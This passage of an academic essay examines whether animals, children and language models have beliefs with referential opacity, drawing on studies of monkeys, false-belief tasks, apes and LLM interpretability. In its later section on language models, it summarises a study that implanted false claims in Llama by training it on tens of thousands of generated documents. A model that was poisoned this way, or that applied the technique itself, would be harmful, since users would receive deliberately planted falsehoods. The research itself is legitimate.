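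Starzak and Newen come closest to building this into an account of belief. They set three conditions for attributing a belief in words. The first two are complex behaviour and states that combine freely. The third is that the animal must respond to new information, group together information about the same object or type of situation, and correct itself when the evidence changes.

Starzak and Newen illustrate the conditions with rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. They take this to involve separate components for the food, the place and the time, which the rat can rearrange when the rules change. Rats can also treat one maze as two independent systems of three arms each, ignoring the remaining two arms. The two systems consist of different arms, so the rat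 has a record of each of two parts of the maze, not two records of one thing.

To group information about one object, a believer must be able to recognise the object again and add to what it knows about it. Opacity occurs when this ability fails in a particular case. So their account implies that opacity can arise in any believer, but not that any believer's states are actually opaque. Their acceptance of rough reports also removes one reason to look for opacity before crediting an animal with a belief.

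### An experiment that would decide

Existing experiments provide most of what a proper merging test would need. Monkeys connect voices with faces, rats combine facts learned on separate occasions, and apes seem to keep count of what is hidden. But no experiment has first shown that an animal has two records and then let it learn that both concern one individual.

Suppose a dozen rhesus monkeys learn to recognize two women, Ann and Beth, who never speak in front of them. The monkeys also learn to recognize two voices that come from behind a wall. Grapes always follow one voice, and nothing follows the other. The voices are Ann's and Beth's, but the monkeys have no way of knowing this. Grapes follow Ann's voice for half of the monkeys and Beth's for the other half, to rule out a natural preference.

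1. Each monkey shows that it can tell the women apart by sight and the voices apart by sound.
2. Ann and Beth stand silently at opposite ends of the enclosure. A monkey for which Ann's voice means grapes should have no preference between them.
3. The monkey watches each woman speak in her own voice, and nobody gives it any grapes.
4. The women stand silently at the two ends again. The monkey should now go to Ann.

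The first stage rules out the explanation that made the goats and Kanzi hard to interpret. The monkeys should be equally hungry at the second and fourth stages, since otherwise a change in what they want could explain a change in what they do. More generally, as Bennett (1990) explains in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, an observer can reconcile a single piece of behaviour with any claim about what the animal believes by adjusting the claim about what it wants. Bennett thinks that only a whole class of situations can support a claim about belief, so many trials with different pairs of women would be better than one.

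A monkey that passed all four stages might have learned only that the sight of Ann goes with that voice and the voice goes with grapes, not that Ann is the woman behind the wall. Psychologists have known since Pavlov that animals form such chains of association. So the experiment needs one more stage, borrowed from the studies of counting. Ann walks silently into a booth, her voice comes from inside, and she walks out again in full view. If the monkey thinks that Ann and the speaker are one person, it should expect the booth to be empty. If it merely associates them, it should expect the speaker to still be inside, and go and look.

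| What the monkey has | Stage 2: goes to Ann? | Stage 4: goes to Ann? | Searches the booth after Ann leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record from the start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two records, and it learns that they concern one person | No | Yes | No |
| Two records, and it learns only that the face and the voice go together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two records, and it learns nothing from watching the women speak | No | No | Yes |

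A second group of monkeys would make the last stage more convincing. At the third stage, they would see Ann standing with her mouth closed while her voice came from a screen beside her. These monkeys should also come to prefer Ann, since she is evidently pleasant to be with, but they should keep searching the booth.

The second row of the table describes what Lois does when she learns who Clark is. A monkey that fitted this row would have thought of Ann in two ways and acted differently depending on which it was using. We still couldn't say exactly how it thought of her, and Davidson doubted that behaviour could ever reveal this. The fourth row would be much less informative, because a monkey might fail to see a moving mouth as a sign of who is speaking. The experimenters could check this beforehand by playing the wrong voice while someone whose voice and face the monkeys already know moves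 her lips.

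## Do children and apes grasp opacity when they grasp false belief?

A monkey that passed the experiment with Ann and Beth would have thought of one woman in two ways, but it might not understand that others do this too. Superman has to understand this to keep his secret from Lois. Psychologists have studied whether children understand it, and they usually call it "aspectuality" instead of opacity.

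These experiments don't test whether the children's own beliefs are opaque, but they can show whether children who understand that beliefs can be false also understand that beliefs are opaque. A child who understood error but not opacity would still have the concept of belief that Davidson required of believers. That concept would leave out opacity, the feature he had used to raise doubts about the dog and the oak.

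### The chocolate and the eraser

Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard test of whether children understand false belief in 1983. In the test, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in a box and leaves. While he is away, somebody moves it to another box. When Max comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Max will look for it. Children under about four tend to name the box where the chocolate is now, while older children name the box where Max left it.

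*Mental files theory of mind* (Huemer, Perner and Leahy, 2017) describes the best-known test that uses an object with a double identity, devised by the psychologists Apperly and Robinson. The child learns that a rubber die is also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz, who doesn't know this, watches the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser go into another. Heinz then wants an eraser, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look.

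Heinz has no false belief about where anything is, but he doesn't think of the die as an eraser, so he should go to the ordinary eraser. Children aged four to six chose the die's box as often as the other, although most had correctly said that Heinz didn't know the die was an eraser. Most children of this age pass the test with the chocolate, but they typically passed tests with double identities only at about six or seven. Understanding that beliefs are opaque therefore seemed to come about two years after understanding that they can be false.

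Some of the early tests measured children's understanding of sentences as much as their understanding of minds. In one from 1987, a thief steals George's watch, and the children learn that the thief has curly red hair, which George doesn't know. The experimenter asks whether it is right to say that George thought, "I must find the man with the curly red hair." Even some children aged six to eight found this difficult. But a child who accepts the sentence may still understand what George knows, and take the description as the speaker's way of picking out the thief, as in a transparent report.

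### A toy that turns inside out

Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, suspected that the eraser task was hard for reasons unrelated to opacity. There are two erasers in the story, so the child has to work out which of them "an eraser" refers to. They designed a task with only one object:

1. The child learns that a small soft toy is a bunny on one side and, when turned inside out, a carrot. A puppet called Susi doesn't know this.
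2. Susi sees the bunny go into the first box, and leaves.
3. The experimenter turns the toy inside out and puts it back.
4. Susi returns and watches the carrot move from the first box to the second.
5. The experimenter asks where Susi will look for her bunny.

The right answer is the first box. Likewise, if Lois saw Clark Kent go into a house and then saw Superman fly out of it to the beach, she would think Clark was still indoors.

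Twenty children aged four and five did this task. On the first trial, 14 passed with toys like the bunny, and 15 passed with toys that changed only a property, such as a red sock that became blue. Fifteen of the same children passed a standard false-belief task. A child might have thought of the toy as a bunny with a carrot hidden inside, so a later experiment used a pen that was also a rattle, and a toy man called Peter whom nobody could recognize in his firefighter's uniform. The 26 children in this experiment, aged three to five, again did about as well on these tasks as on false-belief tasks. Those who passed one kind of task tended to pass the other, with correlations of about 0.8.

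Gut, Haman and colleagues (2020), in *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, doubt that these results close the gap. They point out that groups of 20 are small and that this one mixed four- and five-year-olds, whom earlier research had found to differ. They also object that the experimenter told the children they were playing a trick on Susi. A child who knows that tricks send people to the wrong place could name the first box without thinking about bunnies and carrots.

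One of the control conditions was well suited to detecting this. Another 20 children saw the same trick, but the experimenter asked them where Susi would look for her *carrot*, and the right answer was the second box. The group as a whole tended to answer correctly. But 11 of these children passed the false-belief task, and six of those 11 wrongly named the first box on the first trial with toys like the bunny. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they leave open the possibility that some children had recently discovered that people can be wrong and were applying this too widely.

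A cleverer experiment avoids toys that change their appearance. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018), in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind tasks*, used toy blocks that looked exactly alike. A puppet sees one block go into an empty box and another put down beside it, ready to go in next, and then leaves. What happens next depends on the version:

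- In the version that requires opacity, the experimenter takes the first block out of the box, puts it where the second one was, and puts the second one away. The puppet returns and sees the block go into the box. It is the same block as before, but the puppet takes it for the other one.
- In the version that doesn't, the experimenter only takes the first block out of the box and puts it away. The puppet returns and sees the second block go in.

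In both versions, the puppet thinks the box holds two blocks when it holds one. In the first it has mistaken one block for two, while in the second it has only missed the removal of a block. Fifty children aged three to six did equally well on both versions and on a standard false-belief task, and their scores on the two versions correlated at 0.88.

The children might have been doing simple arithmetic, since the puppet saw two blocks go in and none come out. Oktay-Gür and her colleagues therefore tested 34 more children, aged four to six, with a question that arithmetic couldn't answer. They gave one block to the child and one to the puppet, and asked whose block the puppet thought was lying beside the box. The children did better than chance, and about as well as on a matched question about where the puppet thought a block was. This is the best evidence that children who understand false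 belief can also understand how somebody takes one thing for two.

### Where the gap remains

If four-year-olds can do all this, it is puzzling that five-year-olds fail the task with the die and the eraser. Huemer and colleagues gave four versions of that task to 129 children aged roughly three to seven. Heinz either saw where the die was or only heard about it, either before or after the child learned that the die was also an eraser. The most informative results come from the 70 children who passed a standard false-belief task but failed a harder one about what Max thinks he knows. When Heinz saw the die after these children had learned that it was also an eraser, as in the original task, only 47 per cent of them answered correctly, no better than guessing. In each of the other three versions, at least 73 per cent answered correctly.

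This counts against the idea that the word "eraser" was the problem, because two objects fitted the word in all four versions. Huemer and his colleagues explain the result with mental files. On their account, a child who sees Heinz looking at the die credits him with a file for each thing the child knows it to be, including an eraser. If Heinz only hears the word "die", the child credits him with only a die file. If he saw the die before the child knew that it was also an eraser, the child had no eraser file to give him.

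The explanation fits their own results well but has trouble accounting for the results with the bunny. Those children already knew that the toy was also a carrot when Susi first saw it, so they should have been prone to the same mistake, but most of them avoided it. Still, the explanation does identify a skill, the ability to tell from what someone has *seen* of a thing how they can think of it. A child could lack this skill and still fully understand that people think of things in different ways.

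Gut and colleagues think the difficulty is more fundamental. They tested 120 Polish children, 30 at each age from three to six. In the false-belief task, the child found pencils in a chocolate box, and the experimenter asked whether a woman who had left the room knew there were pencils in it. In a second task, the woman had seen a toy car go into a box, and after she left, the child discovered that the car was also a pen. In a third, a police officer helped a girl across the street, and only the child being tested learned that the officer was the girl's father.

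| Age | Passed false belief | Passed car and pen | Passed police officer and father |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 63% | 67% |
| 6 | 90% | 87% | 93% |

The children passed double-identity tasks about a year later than false-belief tasks. Only six of the 120 passed a double-identity task but not a false-belief task. Gut and colleagues conclude that children first have a coarse concept of belief, which covers only whether a belief is true or false, and later add the idea that someone can know a thing under one true description and not another.

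But the questions were not quite fair to the younger children. A child can say that the woman doesn't know about the pencils by noticing that she hasn't seen them, without working out what she falsely believes. And the question of whether she knows that there is a pen in the box has a transparent reading on which the answer is yes, because the thing she saw go in is a pen.

A second experiment with 75 children mostly avoided the problem of wording by asking which stickers the woman would put on the box. The gap remained, which is the strongest evidence that it is real. At four, 72 per cent of children passed the false-belief task and 28 per cent passed the one with the car. At five, the figures were 80 and 40 per cent, and at six the difference had almost disappeared.

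The researchers also gave the children four stickers, two for each possible content. In the task with the car, the most common mistake was to choose all four, whereas in the false-belief task it was to choose both pictures of pencils. Gut and colleagues take this difference to show that children think about the two tasks with partly different concepts. However, the car was also a pen, and the chocolate box did contain pencils, so the children may have made the same mistake in both tasks by picking whatever was true of the contents.

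Adults presumably understand both false belief and opacity, so testing them can separate difficulty from lack of understanding. In *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults*, Yeung and Cheung (2024) had 35 people read that an object is a fork and also a spoon, and then that a man thinks it is a fork (testing opacity) or a knife (testing false belief). The readers had to reject a picture of him thinking of a spoon. They were right 83 per cent of the time when he thought it was a knife and 77 per cent when he thought it was a fork, and took about equally long. In a later experiment the difference was larger, at 91 against 78 per cent. It disappeared when the sentences described properties such as red and round.

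So opacity can cause extra mistakes in people who have the concept. But part of the difference may come from the task. Someone who thinks a thing is a knife is unlikely to think it's a spoon, but someone who thinks it's a fork could easily know that it's also a spoon. Only the instruction that the man held a single belief about the object ruled this out.

### Toddlers and infants

Children this young can't answer such questions, so researchers watch where they look, how long they search or how they help. In the third experiment by Oktay-Gür and colleagues, 81 two-year-olds saw a woman take a toy pig out of a box and go on searching. If she wrongly thinks another pig is in there, the child can help by offering her one from a bag nearby. If she knows the pigs are gone, she must be after something else, and the child can help by searching the box with her.

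The toddlers took the woman's belief into account when she hadn't seen a pig being removed, but not when she had seen one pig twice and taken it for two. Among those who completed two trials in which she was mistaken, 5 of 12 offered her a pig both times in the first case, and none of 11 did in the second. The samples are small, and Oktay-Gür and her colleagues grant that the second story may have been harder to follow in some way they didn't notice.

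Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill had predicted this pattern. They proposed that people have an early system that tracks which objects someone has encountered and where, but not how that person thought of them. The system would therefore treat anyone who saw Clark Kent leave as having seen Superman leave. Earlier, Low and Watts had found that even adults' eye movements seemed to reflect a person's false belief about where an object was but not about what it was, although the adults answered questions about both correctly. Critics replied that the identity task also required the adults to mentally rotate an object.

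Some studies suggest otherwise. According to Oktay-Gür and colleagues, an experiment on helping found that infants were sensitive to how an adult interpreted a misleading object, but only with some of the objects. Kampis and Kovács (2022), in *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, tested 14-month-old infants with toys that turn inside out. A woman puts a toy in a box and leaves, and a second experimenter turns the toy inside out. The woman comes back and takes out what looks to her like a different toy, so she should think that the first one is still inside. The infants know that the box is empty. Even so, 32 of them searched it for 1.3 seconds longer on average than when the woman had watched the toy change.

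Kampis and Kovács selected these 32, half of the 64 infants tested, because in separate trials they had searched longer for a second toy when they hadn't seen the change themselves. The other half showed no effect of the woman's belief. The selection makes sense, because an infant who doesn't grasp that the toy has two forms can hardly follow somebody else's mistake about it. Kampis and Kovács argue that a distraction caused by the woman's comings and goings should have affected both halves. But the selected infants may just have been more attentive, in which case anything in the scene would have influenced them more. The difference between the two halves also fell slightly short of statistical significance.

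There are doubts about whether children this young track even plain false beliefs. A widely cited 2007 study found that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues repeated it with 160 toddlers in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), with two of the original researchers taking part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to where the person was about to act, so the study found no sign that they anticipated her actions at all. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports another failed replication, with children of two and three. A large collaboration between laboratories tried an easier test, reported in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). The 703 adults looked differently depending on whether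 a person knew where something was, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference.

None of this shows that toddlers lack the ability, and the failed replications measured looking, not helping or searching. But when a method so often fails to detect an understanding of false belief, we can't use it to find out whether those who understand false belief also understand opacity.

### Apes

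Apes had failed false-belief tests for years. Then Christopher Krupenye and his colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man sees where an object is and someone removes it without his knowledge. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) reports that the apes looked in advance at the place where he wrongly believed it was, although they knew it was gone.

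Heyes objected that the apes might not have understood that the films were about people. Movements and colours on the screen could have drawn their eyes to the right place through general processes of attention and memory. She suggested showing them the same events with inanimate shapes, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*. The apes looked in anticipation much less often and showed no significant preference for the right place, which counts against her explanation.

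*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* provides some independent support, though it isn't a repetition of the first experiment. A man tried to open a locked, empty box. The apes were more likely to open the other box, which held his object, if he hadn't seen the object being moved there than if he had.

An ape could do this by expecting people to look for things where they left them. That expectation takes some understanding of minds, since it concerns what people want and have seen, but it doesn't depend on how the man thinks of the object. Nobody in these experiments is mistaken about which thing is which, and nobody seems to have tested whether apes understand opacity. The toddlers' task with the pigs could be adapted for apes. If they helped a man who hadn't seen an object being removed, but not a man who had mistaken one object for two, they would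 be tracking people's errors without tracking how people think of things.

### One idea or two

Someone can predict many mistakes using only a list of where each person last saw each thing. Max last saw his chocolate in the first box, so he will look there. But if the list has a single entry for Superman and Clark Kent, the same method gives the wrong answer for Lois. She has just watched Superman fly to the beach, so it predicts that she will look for Clark Kent there. To predict correctly where she will look, the list needs a separate entry for each way she thinks of him. So someone can predict many mistakes without grasping opacity, and the two-year-olds behaved much as if they were relying on a list with one entry for each thing.

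By contrast, many older children who can answer a question about a false belief can also answer one about a double identity, if the story is simple enough. The two-year gap in the early studies was therefore at least partly a product of the tasks. The one-year gap in the Polish study is harder to dismiss, but the results with blocks make it unlikely that four-year-olds have no notion of opacity. More likely, they have one concept of belief and are slow to apply it when they must work out which descriptions are available to someone.

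The order in which children learn about falsity and opacity is weak evidence about what belief is. Children learn about water long before they learn about H₂O, even though water is H₂O. The list is better evidence, because it shows that a system can represent other people's errors without representing opacity at all. A theory of how states come to be false is similarly incomplete until it also covers how a thinker keeps two records of one thing.

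Infants may keep such records years before they understand that anyone else does. Rakoczy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 14-month-olds saw a bunny go into a box and a carrot come out. Infants who had never met the toy searched for the bunny, as if there were two things, but those who had learned that the toy turned inside out did not. Both groups had seen the bunny go in and not come out, so the first group wasn't simply looking for a missing appearance. This experiment is similar to the one with dyed food that nobody has yet tried on apes, except that it compared infants who knew about the identity with other infants who didn't. In a full merging test, the same infant would make the mistake and then learn that there was only one toy.

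## Do language models have states with the opacity of belief?

Unlike a 14-month-old, a language model can give a fluent answer when asked whether the bunny and the carrot are one toy. That answer may bear on any of three issues: whether the model understands reports of what people believe, whether it has states enough like beliefs to deserve the name, and whether those states resist substitution, so that the model can have one about "Superman" without having the corresponding one about "Clark Kent". A model whose training included a lot of philosophy might explain Lois's mistake perfectly and still have no beliefs.

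A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes a prediction from a text, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The information behind an answer can therefore come from training, through the weights, or from the prompt, the text the model is currently processing. This difference matters a great deal for opacity. Researchers can also read and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, which is a kind of access nobody has to a dog's brain.

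### Reports of what people believe

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested two models that are now very old, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, on Lois's case. They first proved that a language can't have opacity if every expression means the same wherever it occurs and a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts. In such a language, if "Superman" and "Clark Kent" mean the same on their own, swapping them never changes what a sentence means. Swapping them does change what "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" means, so English isn't such a language.

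They suspected that this makes English harder to learn from text alone, and their experiment with an artificial language of logical formulas gave some support. A model built like GPT-2 learned the language so well that a probe, a small classifier that works from a model's activations, was right 98.8 per cent of the time about whether two new formulas had the same truth value. When the researchers changed the language so that a negation could alter the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent.

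For English, they wrote pairs of sentences in which a description replaces a name. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth, while "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" can't. They kept only names and descriptions that the model could connect. The probe sorted these pairs perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting "wants". So the researchers joined the sentences, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and made the swap in one half or the other. The probe was then right 50.4 per cent of the time for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50.

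This is weak evidence about today's models. It may not have been a fair test of understanding even then, because Wu and colleagues expected that people untrained in the task would also call the opaque pairs equivalent.

Later tests check a more basic ability, which is telling what someone believes apart from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a set called KaBLE, which covers the beliefs of the user and of characters named Mary and James. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false.

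In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave this task to ten open models, using 18 ways of expressing a belief and a thousand statements, half of them false. The models did 28 percentage points better on true statements than on false ones when the wording was "believe", and 50 points better when it was "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on false statements.

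The models mostly seem to have answered a different question, rather than failed to grasp that people are sometimes wrong. In 42.9 per cent of a sample of their written reasoning, they checked whether X was true. When they did this on false statements, they answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent when they didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for "believe" and three similar expressions, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. So the models could do the task but mistook it for another one, much as some of the Polish children may have picked whichever stickers were true of the box's contents.

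Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism inside three larger models. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers found that the models answer in four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
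2. Beside each drink, it stores copies of the markers for the character and the container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their markers to find the marker of the right drink.
4. It uses that marker to find the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on a second story, in which tea came first and was the right answer. They then copied the activations at the last token into the run on the story about beer and coffee. Copying a late layer changed the answer to "tea". Copying a layer between the 34th and the 52nd changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers hold only something like "the first drink", and the model looks up the word in that story afterwards.

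The mechanism records who has which information about what, so it resembles the list that would let someone predict many mistakes without grasping opacity. Each container in these stories has only one name, so the experiments don't show whether the mechanism has an entry for each thing or for each name. Its markers depend on the order of mention, which suggests an entry for each name. If a story mentioned a die and later an eraser that was the same object, the model might well give the object two markers and then need something in the text to connect them.

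### What would make a state a belief

Stich thought that automata might have states that play the role of beliefs although nobody could state their content. Language models usually raise the opposite worry. Anyone can state what their sentences seem to say, but it isn't obvious that anything inside them plays the role of a belief. People often doubt it on the grounds that a model only predicts the next token. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, and tracking the truth was one way to do that, as it may also be a good way to predict text.

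They propose four conditions for calling a representation inside a model belief-like, each of which it can meet to some degree.

| Condition | What the representation must do | Does it require opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right on matters where the model should know the truth | No |
| Coherence | Respect logic, and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning | No, and it may count against opacity |
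| Uniformity | Work in the same way for every subject, such as cities and numbers | No |
| Use | Help to determine what the model does | No |

No condition is enough on its own. Other researchers had built probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy, but their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

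Coherence is the condition relevant to Lois. A model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, because they describe the same state of affairs. If "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" also mean the same thing, as Naive Russellians hold, then accepting one and rejecting the other makes a model less coherent. If Devitt is right that the way a symbol presents its referent is part of its meaning, the condition doesn't apply to this pair. Lois would probably count as having beliefs on either view, since Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect anyone's beliefs to be perfectly coherent.

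In 2024 they doubted that behaviour alone could reveal a model's beliefs. The usual way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to offer a bet, but a model can't collect its winnings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) used bets and other decisions anyway, with impressive results. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments had come out. In each area, every model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds.

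Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all the answers about a case with one number between 0 and 1, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is:

log-odds of answering yes = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds of *z*

The two constants vary with the decision but not with the case. Together they determine the value of *z* at which the model switches from no to yes, and β*ⱼ* determines how sharply it switches. For example, if missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, a rational model should switch when the probability of disease reaches one third.

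They estimated *z* from the stated probabilities alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. Using two numbers for each case instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

A state that combines with so many different stakes has much of the flexibility that Starzak and Newen look for in animals. The method doesn't require the state to be opaque, but it could detect opacity. If a Werewolf player appeared in the transcript under two names and the model needed a separate *z* for each, the model would have two degrees of belief about one question.

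Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to find attitudes by examining a model's internal workings. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would list a model's goals and judgments as they occur. During a game of chess, the log might record that the model judges, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers expects researchers to decide what a state represents by considering both what it carries information about, much as Dretske looked at a signal's source, and how the system uses it, much as Millikan looked at the signal's consumer.

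Chalmers describes a feature that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. Other bridges can also activate the feature, so one could ask whether it represents that bridge or bridges of a certain sort. The same difficulty arises with the bird and its butterflies.

Chalmers avoids disputes about minds by allowing "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat can have, so he doesn't require opacity either. A useful log of these attitudes would still have to record opacity. If an entry for Lois said only that she judges a certain man able to fly, nobody could tell from it whom she will call for help. Chalmers also suggests that a stable wrong answer is a sign of a false belief, while an answer that changes with the prompt is a sign of different judgments at different times. Lois falls between these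 cases, because her answers about one man change with the name used for him but are stable under each name.

The most radical position is that models mean nothing by what they write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A speaker's words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
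3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everybody else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still say that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about. They extend this to every word, because the same sounds could belong to many languages and something has to select one. For the second premise, they point out that models learn from text and have no information about the things that words refer to.

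One reply is that models may borrow meanings, as people do when they refer to Aristotle without having met him by using his name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing doesn't remove the need for intentions. If Sita merely repeats a sentence she overheard, the first speaker's intention settles which bat she is reporting. They also reject the reply that meaning consists in how concepts relate to one another.

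Their second premise seems the weaker one. The feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures as well as text. And a model that writes about a bat in a window may go on to recommend opening the window and shutting the cat in another room, which would be strange if nothing in the model favoured the animal over the sports equipment. The dispute is over whether that something is an intention. But the argument doesn't rest on opacity, so even if it succeeded, a model might still hold two unconnected records of one person, as the mail-order company's database did.

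### Facts under another name

Early evidence about substitution came from editing what a model has learned. Chalmers describes how researchers located the activations in GPT-J that were crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the network there so that it produced "Rome". The edit also affected some related outputs, since the model now recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to affect words more than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

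Training on documents implants a false claim more deeply than prompting a model or editing its network directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F used that figure when it wrote software for an oven. The researchers also tested such claims with questions about indirect consequences, like safety rules in commercial bakeries. Most of the implanted claims survived four rounds of argument with another model. Direct editing worked much worse. Putting the claim in the prompt worked at first, but the models often gave it up under pressure.

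In one exception, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. The model's problem is closer to that of someone who knows a fact at the office and forgets it at home than to Lois's, because "gravity" is the same word in both tasks.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about people and things under two different names. The questions covered 14,672 facts, and the alternative names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader from one name to the article under another. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but said that Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, was an actor. It also said that José García Castro played baseball,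 but correctly said that "Pepillo II", the same man, played soccer.

In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7 per cent of the pairs. All the models in the main test, including GPT-4o-mini, were sometimes inconsistent. Changes of spelling or punctuation caused the least inconsistency, while aliases and abbreviations caused more. Larger models within a family tended to be more consistent, and none of the models tested was among the strongest of 2026.

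The names weren't completely separate either. Pythia-12B's accuracy under an alternative name rose with how often its training text used that name, but also with how often the text mentioned the person under any name. With the other factor held constant, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with all mentions of the person and 0.064 with uses of the particular name. These effects are small, but if the model stored information under each name separately, more text about David Guetta shouldn't help it with Jack Back, unless facts about famous people are just easier to guess.

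### Opacity or poor retrieval

Jack Back is an alias of David Guetta. A model that calls Jack Back an actor may have two records of the same man. It may also have no record of Jack Back and be guessing, or have a single record that it retrieves reliably from the name "David Guetta" but only sometimes from "Jack Back". Similarly, a person may fail to recognize an old schoolmate's married name and then remember who she is. That lapse doesn't show that the person believed the two names belonged to different women.

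The rate of inconsistency doesn't settle this. Suppose a model has one record of each person but makes random errors, so that it answers 80 per cent of questions correctly under any name. Its answers to a pair of questions will then disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which is more than Pythia-12B's 23.7 per cent. The comparison with spelling is better evidence, because random errors should cause as much inconsistency with a missing full stop as with a pseudonym, and they didn't. So the name matters, but this could be because some names are poor cues.

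The best-known failure of this general kind is the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't go from B to A. For example, a model could learn the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey through Time" and still be unable to name the film's director.

A model trained on a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a film may fail to name her when asked who directed it. This may look like opacity, because Daphne Barrington and the film's director are one person. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what happens when a different kind of training removes this failure. With standard training, models answered almost none of these reversed questions. The researchers then trained Gemma-3 4B to reconstruct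 sentences with parts hidden, and it answered 45.0 per cent of the questions about invented celebrities. BERT-large, which always learns by filling in hidden words, reached 86.4 per cent. But when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, both models scored zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared activations and found that those for a fact and its reverse remained far apart in both models. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a pair of activations came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. The training seems to have added a second entry for the reverse direction rather than produced one entry that works both ways, although the researchers don't rule out a more complicated connection.

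Having two entries for one fact is different from having two files on one person. Lois lacks the information that Superman is Clark Kent, whereas these models had learned the information that connects Daphne Barrington with the film but could retrieve it in only one direction. Similarly, people who can recite the alphabet may hesitate over which letter comes before Q, but nobody would explain this by saying that they have two sets of beliefs about P. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this reading with artificial data that separates word order from the meaning of a relation. It traces the reversal curse to word order. Models that saw facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

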